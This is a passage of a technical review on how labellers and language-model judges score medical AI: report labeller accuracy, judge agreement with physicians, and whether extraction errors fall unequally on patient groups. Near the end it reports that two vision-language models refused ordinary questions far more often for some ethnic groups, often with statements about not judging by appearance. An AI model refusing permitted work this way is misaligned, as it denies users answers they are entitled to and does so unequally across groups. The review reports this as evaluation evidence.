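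A German version of the CheXpert labeller showed a similar pattern of accuracy to the others. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) reports F1 scores that varied by finding, from 80% to 99.5% for mentions, 62.4% to 98.1% for negation and 35.3% to 72.5% for uncertainty.

Reporting style can matter as much as language. The Brazilian hospital's reports follow templates, and most state that the heart is not enlarged. Standard sentences like this are easy to match in any language, and the labeller's negation F1 for an enlarged heart was 99.6% on these reports, compared with 78.1% on the English reports from Boston.

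### Do language models read reports better?

*CLEAR* compares several tools with three radiologists, who independently labelled 100 abnormal reports from MIMIC-CXR and settled disagreements by vote and discussion. The table gives F1 for findings labelled positive and negative. The averages weight the 13 findings equally, while the pooled figures count all the labels together, so common findings dominate.

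| Tool | Positive, average | Positive, pooled | Negative, average | Negative, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 80.5% | 93.4% | 47.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with five examples | 79.4% | 92.4% | 74.4% | 95.8% |
| CheXbert | 69.5% | 89.7% | 49.8% | 95.2% |
| CheXpert rules | 67.4% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 94.8% |

The language models were better at positive findings, mostly the rarer ones. GPT-4o led CheXbert by 11 points on the average but by under 4 on the pooled score. With only 100 reports, some of the rare findings must have had very few cases.

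GPT-4o was also clearly worse than both older tools at negative findings when the labels were pooled, probably because of the labelling conventions more than poor reading. A report that describes clear lungs without mentioning consolidation could count as negative or unclear, depending on the convention. Five worked examples raised Llama's average on negative findings from 63.0% to 74.4%, presumably because they showed it the annotators' convention. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably read better, but they would still need to be told the convention.

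Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) reported much higher accuracy in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*. They had GPT-4o fill in a form with 25 to 29 findings for German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. Between 98.1% and 99.0% of its labels were correct, depending on the body part and hospital.

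That range is less impressive than it looks, because most findings on such a form are absent. In one set of collarbone reports, 436 of the 6,058 labels for the nine findings with published counts were "present". A program that labelled every finding "absent" would probably score around 90%.

Small error rates also add up when a report has many labels. If 98.8% of labels are right and errors are independent, 73% of reports with 26 labels will have no errors. In fact, 78.5% of those collarbone reports had none, and the figure ranged from 71.3% to 85.5% across all the test sets.

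GPT-4o had the most trouble with uncertain findings. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, identified them in 238 reports, and GPT-4o detected them in 147 of those (62%). This weakness barely lowers accuracy over all the labels because uncertain findings were so rare.

### Same hospital, different definitions

The clearest evidence on whether accuracy carries over between datasets comes from *ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared labellers on three sets of hand-labelled reports. Two sets came from MIMIC-CXR but used different labelling schemes. The third came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and used the same scheme as one of the MIMIC-CXR sets.

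Yu and colleagues also trained small language models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on 22,000 reports labelled by CheXbert. The first three columns below show F1 for recognising findings as present. The last three show average F1 for telling present, absent and uncertain findings apart, scored only on findings that the annotators had labelled.

| Tool | Present: MIMIC, scheme 1 | MIMIC, scheme 2 | NIH, scheme 2 | Three-way: MIMIC, scheme 1 | MIMIC, scheme 2 | NIH, scheme 2 |
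|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 88.1% | 80.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| CheXpert rules | 83.6% | 70.9% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 43.3% | 49.5% |
| ChestPheNoT-3B | 84.2% | 81.3% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 67.5% | 58.7% |

CheXbert's three-way score fell by 28 points between two sets of reports from the same hospital that have 62 reports in common. Differences in reporting style can hardly explain the drop, so it must come mainly from the labels. The second set's labelling scheme merges pneumonia into broader categories and treats some statements about stability as uncertain. Uncertain findings made up 13% of the labels in the first set and 18% in the second.

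CheXbert's three-way score fell a further 10 points on reports from another institution labelled under the same scheme, but its score for findings that were present rose slightly. At that institution, 26% of the labels were uncertain.

The first set may also overstate the accuracy of the CheXpert family of tools. The radiologist who labelled it co-authored the CheXpert paper and followed its guidelines, so the labels and the tools share the same conventions. A radiologist working on *CLEAR* also found errors in these labels, including missing labels for conditions mentioned in the reports.

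The small model did slightly worse than its teacher model, CheXbert, on the first set but beat it by 2 points at recognising present findings in the NIH reports. It also gives a sentence from the report as evidence for each label, which neither older tool does. GPT-4.1 judged that the sentence supported the label for 89% of present findings and 96% of absent ones, but only 42% of uncertain ones.

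Even that 42% partly reflects different definitions of uncertainty. The small model often quoted words such as "stable" or "unchanged" as evidence of uncertainty. The annotators' scheme reasonably allows this, since "heart size is stable" doesn't reveal whether the heart is enlarged, but the instructions to GPT-4.1 ruled it out.

### A labeller compared with its own relatives

Some of the highest accuracy figures come from CT, where it is less clear what they measure. Wang and colleagues used a labeller to score CT reports written by five models. For scans from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs, the labeller was a published classifier based on RadBERT, a version of BERT for radiology. Its F1 against CT-RATE's official labels was 98.1%, with 99.4% precision and 96.9% recall. They conclude that labelling introduces little error.

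However, the official labels also came from a tool, a BERT-based model that extracted them from the reports, with some quality checks against human annotations (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025, *More performant and scalable*). Wang and colleagues chose RadBERT because CT-RATE's creators had used it, so the classifier is probably closely related to the tool that produced the official labels. The 98.1% may therefore mostly measure agreement between two versions of the same tool. If both misread the same phrase, the error counts as a correct answer. A better test would compare the classifier with radiologists who had labelled the reports from scratch.

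Li and colleagues had three general language models label the same collection of about 50,000 scans for around $3. The models' F1 scores against the official labels were 88.6%, 91.0% and 92.8%. These scores are clearly lower than RadBERT's, but they may understate the models' accuracy, because a model that corrected a mistake in the official labels would be marked wrong.

Li and colleagues also found that the three language models varied most on medical material, atelectasis and lung opacity, which they attribute to unclear definitions. Image classifiers trained on the models' labels had AUCs between 84.2% and 84.9%, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the official labels. This is only weak evidence that the models' labels were no worse, since training can tolerate a fair amount of label error.

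Wang and colleagues trained a separate labeller for Merlin, a collection of abdominal CTs labelled for 30 findings. Its average F1 on new reports was 95.3%, ranging from 83.3% for metastatic disease to 100.0% for atelectasis, coronary calcification and fatty liver. Radiologists rarely agree perfectly even on simple labels, so the scores of 100% suggest that the labeller learned another program's rules. We can't tell from the two averages which collection is easier to label, because the findings and the sources of the labels differ.

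None of this overturns Wang and colleagues' main result, that models mention far fewer findings in reports than they identify when questioned. RadBERT would have to miss more than four-fifths of the findings in the reports for labelling errors alone to explain HuluMed-7B's drop in recall.

### Right about the report, wrong about the patient

A labeller can interpret a report perfectly and still mislabel the patient, because the report may be incomplete or mistaken. Chambon and colleagues compared automatic labels with two sets of human labels, one from the text of 339 reports and one from the images of 154 examinations. They counted uncertain findings as positive and unmentioned ones as negative. The table shows CheXbert's average F1 over 14 labels, by the part of the report it received.

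| Text given to CheXbert | Against labels from text | Against labels from images |
|---|---|---|
| Impression only | 93% | 34% |
| Findings only | 65% | 44% |
| Full report | 74% | 41% |

Chambon and colleagues highlight the best score in each column, 93% and 44%, but these come from different parts of the report. Labels from the Impression agree best with the text but worst with the images, probably because the Findings section lists more of what the radiologist saw, while the annotators' text labels followed the Impression more closely.

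Most of this gap would remain even with a better labeller. When Jain and colleagues compared a radiologist's labels for reports with labels from the images, F1 for "No Finding" was 38.1%, with a kappa of 0.292. That is roughly the best result to expect from a labeller that reads reports as well as a radiologist.

However, some of the mismatch comes from extraction. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts relabelled 120 X-rays from CheXpert, and at least one of them disagreed with the dataset's label on 70. The original report supported the experts in 64 of those cases and the dataset in five. On MIMIC-CXR X-rays, reports supported the experts especially often when the experts had changed a label to "No Finding", which would happen if the labeller had misread negations.

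If all 64 were labelling errors, more than half of these labels would be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 above 90% on the text. The 120 X-rays may not have been typical of the dataset, and a report could mention the experts' finding without contradicting the original label. The result is good evidence that these datasets contain serious extraction errors, but not of how common those errors are.

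Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error more clearly in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*. They used three language models to extract from CT reports how narrow each coronary artery was. They sorted the narrowing into six grades, from 0% to 100%, and made two comparisons with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

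The three models agreed closely with radiologists' annotations of the CT reports (kappa 0.957 to 0.969), but much less with invasive angiography (kappa 0.411 to 0.453), in which doctors inject dye through a catheter to see the arteries directly. Plain text patterns also agreed closely with the annotations (kappa 0.946), presumably because radiologists grade narrowing in fairly standard terms.

The researchers had both annotations and angiography results for 138 arteries. For 42 of these, the extracted CT result and the angiography result differed on whether the artery was seriously blocked. The model had extracted the CT report correctly for 38 of the 42, so the error came from the scan, the radiologist's reading of it, or the angiography result, which a language model had also extracted from a report.

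Doctors mostly send patients for invasive angiography when the CT looks worrying, and CT tends to overestimate narrowing, so this group probably contains an unusual number of disagreements. The lower kappa therefore doesn't apply to CT scans in general.

The models' token probabilities helped identify extraction errors. When the two most likely grades had similar probabilities, the extracted grade was more often wrong. The same signal added almost nothing to predictions of whether the CT and angiography results would disagree, so a labeller's confidence is of little use for judging whether the radiologist was right.

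### Do labellers still work on model-written text?

The accuracy figures above all come from radiologists' text, but evaluators often apply the same tools to text from vision-language models, which can look very different. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, collected reports on 478 emergency patients from radiologists and five models. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, while the models' medians ranged from 10 words for AIRead to 275 for MedGemma.

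Longer reports give a labeller more chances to make a mistake. Under the CheXpert rules, a single positive mention of a finding makes the report positive for that finding, however many negative mentions there are. Suppose the labeller misreads 1% of negated mentions as positive. A report that rules out pneumothorax once then has a 1% chance of a false positive, while one that rules it out five times has a chance of about 5%, if the errors are independent.

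Models also write sentences that radiologists seldom put in a finished report, such as "A pneumothorax would appear as a visible pleural line. The line on the right is a skin fold." Unless a rule covers "would appear", the CheXpert labeller marks pneumothorax as present. It could make several such errors on reasoning that describes several diagnoses and rules them out.

CheXbert processes only the first 512 tokens of a text. Nearly all radiologists' reports fit within that limit, and a typical MedGemma report in the study by Lim, Lee and colleagues probably would too. But models that reason at length can write thousands of tokens before they reach a conclusion, and CheXbert would then label the early speculation and miss the diagnosis.

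Large language models should handle length, hypotheticals and retractions better, because they can take the whole text into account. But, as described earlier, a capable extractor may make a diagnosis that the text doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues took the simpler precaution of shuffling the sentences in their Merlin labeller's training reports, because models may present findings in a different order from radiologists. This should help with differences in order, but not with reasoning that reverses an earlier conclusion, because its meaning depends on the order of the sentences.

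Lim, Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that labellers still work on model-written reports. They used CheXGPT, a BERT-based labeller trained on 3 million chest X-ray reports, to extract findings from all the reports, then compared these with same-day CT scans. Lingshu's reports had the lowest sensitivity of any model for pleural effusion, at 21.3%. Three radiologists who read the reports themselves also judged Lingshu the worst, with unacceptable and clinically significant misses in 43.0% of their ratings, so labelling errors probably don't explain its poor result.

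Broad agreement of this kind can't validate the individual figures, though. MedGemma's specificity for pleural effusion was 75.0%, so the labeller, CheXGPT, found an effusion in MedGemma's reports for a quarter of the patients who had none on CT. MedGemma may have reported effusions that weren't there, or CheXGPT may have misread some of its many negative statements. A person would have to read those reports to tell which.

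For the same reason, a labeller's accuracy on one model's reports may not apply to another's. If CheXGPT makes more mistakes on 275-word reports than on 10-word ones, some of the measured difference between MedGemma and AIRead comes from the labeller. To check this, radiologists would need to label a sample of each model's reports without seeing the labeller's answers.

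## How well do language-model judges recognise a correct diagnosis?

A report labeller can only return findings from its list, so evaluators often use a language-model judge to mark answers to open questions such as "What is the diagnosis?" Judges are good at separating clear matches from clear mismatches. They make most of their mistakes on answers close to the correct diagnosis, and these mistakes can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the task and the judge's instructions.

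### Why not count shared words?

An older approach, which needs less compute, measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference. BLEU, a machine translation metric, counts how many of the answer's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. ROUGE, a text summarisation metric, measures overlap in a similar way. BERTScore compares word embeddings instead, so different words with related meanings can also raise the score.

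Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness when the text is only the name of a disease. If the correct diagnosis is "basal cell carcinoma" and a model answers "squamous cell carcinoma", two of the three words match. ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, gives the answer 67%, although it names a different cancer. "Ringworm" scores 0% against "tinea corporis", although both name the same infection. BERTScore, which compares meanings, is unreliable for diseases such as psoriasis and eczema, which are related but different diagnoses.

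In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on mostly rare skin cases from published case reports. They scored the final diagnoses with several overlap metrics and with DeepSeek-R1 as a judge. The table shows the scores for five of the models as percentages.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-2B-MPO | 1.9 | 6.3 | 81.3 | 4.3 |
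| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.1 | 7.6 | 81.7 | 11.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 81.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.8 | 14.6 | 84.0 | 15.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 6.9 | 19.1 | 85.3 | 26.1 |

MedGemma-27B is best on every measure, so the overlap metrics carry some information about accuracy. But LLaVA-Med has the lowest BLEU and BERTScore of the five models and the second-highest judged accuracy. BERTScore also barely separates the models, varying by only four points while judged accuracy varies sixfold.

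This table can't show which measure is right, because the judge may also be wrong. Better evidence comes from three dermatologists, who rated how similar the predicted and correct diagnoses were in 50 cases. Their ratings had almost no correlation with BERTScore (rank correlation −0.01). They also chose the more similar diseases from pairs, and BERTScore matched 52.7% of their choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

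Liu and colleagues had more success with embeddings from DermLIP, a model trained on over a million skin images with text. These matched 78.0% of the dermatologists' choices and correlated with their ratings at 0.35. That correlation is modest, although the researchers call it strong, and it is probably too weak for deciding whether a single answer is correct.

Exact matching, the strictest form of overlap, can also change which model looks better. *GRASP* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to train vision-language models on short answers, compares 12 models on open questions about images from a source not used in training. Fleming-VL scored 16.9% by exact match and MediX-R1 scored 3.3%, but MediX-R1 came out ahead, with 23.2% to Fleming-VL's 19.4%, when a judge decided whether the answers meant the same as the references.

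### What the judge sees

The simplest design gives the judge the model's answer and the reference, and asks whether they mean the same thing. Dong and colleagues use it for answers of a few words. Their program uses exact match to score yes/no questions and pairs in which only one answer contains a negation. It does not send answers of more than six words to the judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The judge compares the remaining pairs without the image.

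A judge that is given the reference diagnosis can mark a vague answer correct because the two are compatible. For example, one model in the study answered "lung opacity" for an X-ray whose reference was pneumonia. A judge might accept this because pneumonia causes opacities, but so do many other conditions.

A judge also can't recover an answer that an earlier step has lost. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B had a judged accuracy of 5.1% when the prompt required it to write its reasoning and then its answer between special tags, compared with 24.8% with its usual prompt.

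Another design hides the correct answer from the judge. *ROUNDS*, the text-only study that compared diagnosis with and without answer options, works like this:

1. The model answers without options and ends with a line that names its final diagnosis.
2. A program compares that line with the original multiple-choice options and accepts one if the wording is close enough and clearly closer than for any other option.
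3. If no option qualifies, a judge (GPT-5-mini) receives the diagnosis, the question and the options. It returns the letter of the option that names the same condition, or "NONE".
4. The program checks the letter against the key.

The judge can't favour the correct option because it isn't told which one is correct. But a short list makes it more likely to pick whichever option is nearest to the model's answer. If the model names a complication of the correct disease and the other options are unrelated diseases, the judge may pick the correct disease and give the model full credit, even though the prompt says not to count complications. This design also works only for questions that originally had options.

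When an answer is long, evaluators can split the judging into two steps. Liu and colleagues first have DeepSeek-R1 read the whole response and return only the name of the final diagnosis, or "None" if there isn't one. They then use a second prompt to compare that name with the reference diagnosis. The first prompt doesn't include the reference, so the reference can't influence the extraction.

However, the extractor is instructed to remove words such as "possibly" and "likely". The second step doesn't have the original text, so it can't distinguish a guess from a firm diagnosis. Errors from the two steps also add up, and a strong extractor may supply a diagnosis that the model never made, as described earlier.

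Lists of diagnoses need a further rule, because one item could match several others. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked language models to diagnose emergency patients from written records without images. Their judge pairs items in the model's list with the recorded diagnoses, using each item at most once, and returns the number of pairs. Suppose the record lists pneumonia and atrial fibrillation, and the model answers "pneumonia, lung infection, heart failure". Only one pair is possible, so precision is 33% and recall is 50%. Without this rule, the model could get credit for the same disease twice.

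The judge's instructions also count diagnoses that differ only in specificity as matches. The researchers used free text because a single category of diagnosis codes covers 210 distinct diagnoses and loses details such as the side of the body and which bone is involved. A judge that ignores specificity can lose the same details. It also returns only a number, so nobody can check which diagnoses it paired.

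Liu and colleagues instead use DermLIP embeddings to match their lists, pairing diagnoses whose similarity exceeds a cut-off. They chose the cut-off by measuring how similar the word "none" was to real diagnoses. This excludes meaningless matches, but the remaining pairs may still be different diseases. Their extractor also includes conditions that a response considered and ruled out, which is defensible when extracting a list of possibilities but would be a serious error when extracting a final diagnosis.

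Even with a perfect judge, the score would penalise listing several possible diagnoses, although doing so is sensible in an emergency. A clinician working from the same emergency records named 2.6 diagnoses per patient on average, compared with about 1.4 in the reference. The clinician found 68% of the diagnoses that the records clearly supported, but their precision was only 20%.

### Physician checks on medical images

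The audit by Dong and colleagues is the most informative check of a judge on image questions. Two physicians independently reviewed 200 pairs of answers and references, seeing the image and the question but not the judge's verdict or the model's name. The researchers deliberately included 60 pairs that were close in meaning but that the judge had called different.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Physicians agreed with each other | Judge agreed with both |
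|---|---|---|---|
| Judge said "same" | 70 | 67 | 66 (98.5%) |
| Judge said "different", close in meaning | 60 | 46 | 36 (78.3%) |
| Judge said "different", chosen at random | 70 | 66 | 66 (100%) |
| All | 200 | 179 | 168 (93.9%) |

The judge made 11 errors. In ten, it rejected a close answer that both physicians accepted, and in the other it wrongly accepted an answer. If that pattern holds for the rest of the data, the published accuracies are more likely to be too low than too high.

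The physicians also found the close pairs difficult and agreed on only 46 of the 60. Some of the judge's apparent weakness on these pairs may be due to questions that have no clear answer.

During development, the researchers found errors involving X-ray projections, broader and narrower terms, and levels of detail, and they put these on a blocklist before the audit began. The 93.9% therefore describes a judge with known mistakes removed, and another team using the same model on new questions might get a lower score. The result also applies only to short answers, since the references have one to three words.

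In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested whether the confidence of eight openly available vision-language models matched their accuracy on questions about medical images. They used a language-model judge to score the answers, and compared this judge with larger judges and with human experts. An overly strict judge would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

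The main result, that the models' confidence exceeds their accuracy, is hard to explain by judge error. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94.3% and an accuracy of 60.5%. For judge error to account for that gap, 86% of the answers the judge rejected would have to be correct. The share is lowest for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, at 36%, and even that error rate would be easy to notice.

Judging whether diagnoses are equivalent also affects the confidence figure. Byun and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers and grouping those with the same meaning. If the grouping is too loose, different diagnoses are counted as the same answer, which inflates the model's measured confidence.

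### Checks on text-only cases

The other validation studies use written cases without images. The judges in these studies also compare one diagnosis with another, but the answers may be longer or more varied than answers to image questions.

In *ROUNDS*, two resident physicians reviewed 70 diagnoses, half of which the judge had accepted as matches. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of their ratings, and agreed with each other on 84.6% of the diagnoses. The judge's errors were mostly false matches. The physicians confirmed a match in only 46 of their 67 ratings of diagnoses the judge had accepted (68.7%), and found one in just 1 of their 68 ratings of those it had rejected. In most of the matches they didn't confirm, the model had named a condition related to the correct one, or a narrower version of it.

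This leniency matters because the judge decided a large share of the scores. Across the seven models, average accuracy without answer options was 35.0% with text matching alone and 57.0% after the judge scored the answers that text matching could not resolve. If 31% of the matches the judge added are wrong, about 7 of those 22 points should be subtracted. The gap between multiple-choice and open questions would then grow from the 20 points *ROUNDS* reports to about 27.

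Li, Guo and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's results by hand. The judge's number of matched diagnoses agreed with the manual count in 94 results and differed by one in the other six. This is encouraging, but comparing counts is an easier test than checking which diagnoses were paired. The reference has only about 1.4 diagnoses per patient, so the count is usually very small, and a judge can get it right while pairing the wrong items.

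*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of physician scores, with 9,217 from seven studies. It compares them with scores from eight language-model judges on five tasks. Each task has its own scoring guide, and only two of the five are mainly about whether the diagnosis is right. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were close, even if they were not identical. The table shows the best of three commercial judges on each task.

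| Task | Two physicians | Best commercial judge and physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnosis, emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point scale | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Quality of consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

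The judges appear to be about as good as physicians on three tasks, but this depends on choosing the best judge after seeing the results. On the 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of responses, compared with 28–30% for Claude and GPT-5. No single untrained judge matched physicians on all five tasks.

The comparison also slightly favours the judges. Buckley and colleagues usually compared the judges' scores with one the physicians had agreed on together or with the average of several scores. Such a score contains less individual variation than one physician's opinion, so it is easier to agree with.

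The judges were not consistently more generous or harsher than physicians. On the published hospital cases, physicians gave an average score of 88%, while the three commercial judges gave between 71% and 80%. Claude was the harshest judge on those cases, but on the emergency cases it gave 82% while physicians gave 78%. A leniency correction based on one task could therefore make scores on another less accurate.

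### Why the agreement figures can't be ranked

The table shows why these results cannot be used to rank the judges.

| Study | Sample | What counted as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 200 short answers, 60 deliberately close | Same verdict as both physicians | 93.9% |
| *ROUNDS* | 70 answers that text matching left unresolved | Same option as a physician | 80.7% |
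| Li, Guo and colleagues | 100 lists of diagnoses | Same number of matches | 94% |
| Buckley and colleagues, hospital cases | Lists of possible diagnoses | Within one point on a scale from 0 to 5 | 87% |

The share of difficult cases in an audit strongly affects the result. Dong and colleagues would have reported 78% for the same judge if they had audited only their close pairs, and 100% if they had audited only random mismatches. The *ROUNDS* sample is probably nearer to the difficult end, because a program had already dealt with the answers whose wording matched an option.

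A judge's measured agreement with physicians also depends on whether the study includes pairs on which the physicians disagreed. Dong and colleagues left out such pairs. On 15 of them, one physician said "same" and the other "different", so the judge must have agreed with exactly one of them. Including those ratings, as *ROUNDS* does, lowers the judge's agreement from 93.9% to about 90%.

Buckley and colleagues define agreement most differently from the other studies. On their scale for diagnoses, a 5 means the list includes the correct diagnosis. If a physician gives a 5 and the judge gives a 4, this counts as agreement, even though they disagree about whether the correct diagnosis is on the list.

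The 68.7% in *ROUNDS* is a positive predictive value, so it would be higher if the same judge graded a stronger model, even if the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same.

### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers often check a language-model judge against a second one instead of against a physician. Li, Guo and colleagues did this for all 6,975 test predictions. The two judges counted the same number of matches in 89.7% of cases, and their counts differed by at most one in 99.9%.

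This shows that the scores don't depend much on which of those two judges is used, but not that the scores are right. If both judges follow an instruction to ignore differences in specificity, they will both accept many answers that a physician might reject.

In Buckley and colleagues' results, physicians gave the responses an average score of 74% on the 19-point scale, while GPT-5 gave the same responses 59% and Claude gave them 57%. A researcher who compared only the two models' averages might have been reassured by how close they were.

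A second judge can help identify answers that a physician needs to review. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense to review those answers first if time is limited. Some answers on which they agree also need checking, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any error that both judges make.

### Should a judge be the default?

For open questions, the alternatives to a language-model judge are mostly worse. Exact matching rejects correct synonyms, BERTScore has almost no relationship with dermatologists' opinions, and physicians can't review every answer from a dozen models. A judge's errors also often leave the direction of a result unchanged. *ROUNDS* also tested whether models abandon a correct diagnosis after misleading advice. All seven did worse when the advice was attributed to clinicians than when it was attributed to untrained neighbours, under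 both scoring methods. The size of the difference depended more on the method. For MedGemma-27B, it was 25.9 points with text matching and 36.8 points with the judge.

Training can also make a judge score more like physicians. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model that hospitals can run on their own computers, and its agreement with physicians on the published hospital cases rose from 82% to 92%. On the 19-point scale, training on 93 scored responses to just two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Adding scored examples to the prompt was less reliable, and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

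A language-model judge trained on scores from a panel of physicians reproduces their scoring tendencies, including any leniency. It can score new answers much as the panel would, which is useful for comparing models over time, but its agreement with the panel doesn't show that the panel's scores were correct.

So far, there is weak evidence against the common concern that judges favour answers from their own model. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the three commercial judges on the four tasks they tested. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini agreed with the physicians on 78.9% of ratings for its own answers and 81.0% of ratings for other models' answers. The 78.9% figure comes from only 19 ratings, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large preference. Li, Guo and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model to judge a competition that another Qwen3.5 model won. The winner had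 a large lead and had trained on data from the same benchmark, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, although a high overall agreement rate would not rule out favouritism.

Language is a bigger gap in the evidence. Dong and colleagues and Byun and colleagues both included SLAKE, a bilingual image dataset, but kept only its English questions. Their results don't show whether a judge would recognise a German abbreviation or a Japanese synonym as reliably as an English one. If the judge rejected more correct answers in one language, the model being tested would appear worse at medicine in that language.

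Judges are also less repeatable than parsers. When *ROUNDS* rescored 6,102 unchanged conversations, about 3% of the labels changed, although no accuracy figure changed by more than 0.8 points. A judge's reply must also be parsed. Buckley and colleagues asked for a score in JSON and used text patterns when that failed. If a score was still missing, they replaced it with the value farthest from the physicians' score, so that missing scores could not improve a judge's measured agreement with the physicians.

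A judge is therefore a reasonable default for open answers, but not for questions that a parser can score reliably. Evaluators should publish the exact prompt, including whether a broader or narrower diagnosis counts, and use one fixed version of the judge. They should also ask physicians to check a sample of answers from every model in the comparison. The sample should include plenty of near misses, because a few hundred randomly chosen answers could easily show high agreement between judge and physicians while containing hardly any of the cases that judges get wrong.

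## Do extraction errors fall unequally on patient groups?

Researchers often test whether a medical model works worse for some patients than for others, for example by comparing its accuracy for men and women. If an extractor produces the scores, a gap can arise because the model diagnoses one group less accurately or because the extractor makes more mistakes on that group's texts. Suppose a model gets 80% of diagnoses right in both groups, but the extractor marks 5% of its correct answers as wrong in one group and 15% in the other. If the extractor accepts no wrong answers, the published accuracies will be 76% and 68%, and most readers will attribute the gap to the model.

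When a label's error rates differ between the groups being compared, epidemiologists call it differential misclassification. It can affect automatic reference labels too.

Very few researchers have measured whether extraction errors fall unequally on patient groups. The best check so far used radiologists' reports and found worse labels for the oldest patients but no significant difference by sex or ethnicity. Studies that measure this on text written by a vision-language model are hard to find, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

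### Why the errors might differ

Coexisting disease is probably the most important reason extraction errors might fall unequally on patient groups. Older patients tend to have more conditions at once, so texts about them cover more findings that an extractor could get wrong. But the effect may be small in practice. In MIMIC-CXR, texts for older patients averaged 62.9 words and 5.13 labelled observations, compared with 60.2 words and 5.01 observations for younger patients (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*).

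Texts about some groups may also contain more hedging, and labellers are much worse at uncertain findings than at definite ones. If a patient has both heart failure and a chronic lung disease, for example, a radiologist may see several possible explanations for one shadow. Rabaey and colleagues also found far more hedging about pneumonia than about pneumothorax, so a group with more suspected pneumonia would have more labels that are easy to get wrong.

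Even if an extractor reads every group's texts equally well, a smaller share of its positive labels will be correct in groups where the diagnosis is rarer. According to the automatic labels in MIMIC-CXR, 4.0% of White patients' X-rays show a pneumothorax, compared with 1.8% of Black patients'. If those prevalences are right, an extractor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity in both groups would be correct in 80% of its positive labels for White patients but only 64% for Black patients.

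A model may also decline to answer more often for some groups. *VISTA* (2026) tested six general-purpose models outside medicine and found large differences in two of them. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Many of the refusals were statements that one shouldn't judge people by their appearance. A model is less likely to write this about an X-ray than about a face, but photographs of skin might also prompt it.

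If an evaluation counts refusals as wrong, differences in refusal rates this large would outweigh most differences in diagnostic skill. A model that is right 80% of the time when it answers would score 39% for a group with Qwen2-VL's highest refusal rate and 52% for a group with its lowest.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random label errors from systematic ones. If labels are randomly wrong more often in one group, a model can look worse for that group even though it is equally good at recognising the disease. Systematic errors, such as often labelling one group's sick patients healthy, can train a model to make the same errors. The evaluation won't reveal this if the test labels are wrong in the same way.

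### A radiologist checks 1,200 reports

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They took 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert rules had labelled "No Finding", roughly 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity (White, Black or other). A board-certified radiologist read each report, without the X-ray or any other patient information, and decided whether it described a normal result.

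Only 64.1% did. The share did not differ significantly by sex, ethnic category or combinations of the two. It did differ by age, with the worst labels for patients over 80 and the best for those aged 18 to 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bad labels may partly explain why the image classifiers they trained on them also performed worst for the oldest patients. They add that coexisting disease in older patients makes reports harder to label for both people and programs.

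The age difference could arise even if the labeller read older and younger patients' reports equally well. The check measured how often a "No Finding" label was right (its positive predictive value), which depends on how many patients are healthy. The labeller gave "No Finding" to 63% of the X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 but only 23% of those of patients over 80. In the small Boston test described earlier, it gave that label to 87% of normal reports and about 6% of abnormal ones. If those rates held at every age, about 97% of the "No Finding" labels would be right for the younger group and just under 80% for the older one.

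This distinction matters little to anyone who uses the labels, because a "No Finding" label is less trustworthy for an 85-year-old either way. But it affects the remedy, since a better labeller for older patients' reports would help only if the error rates themselves differ.

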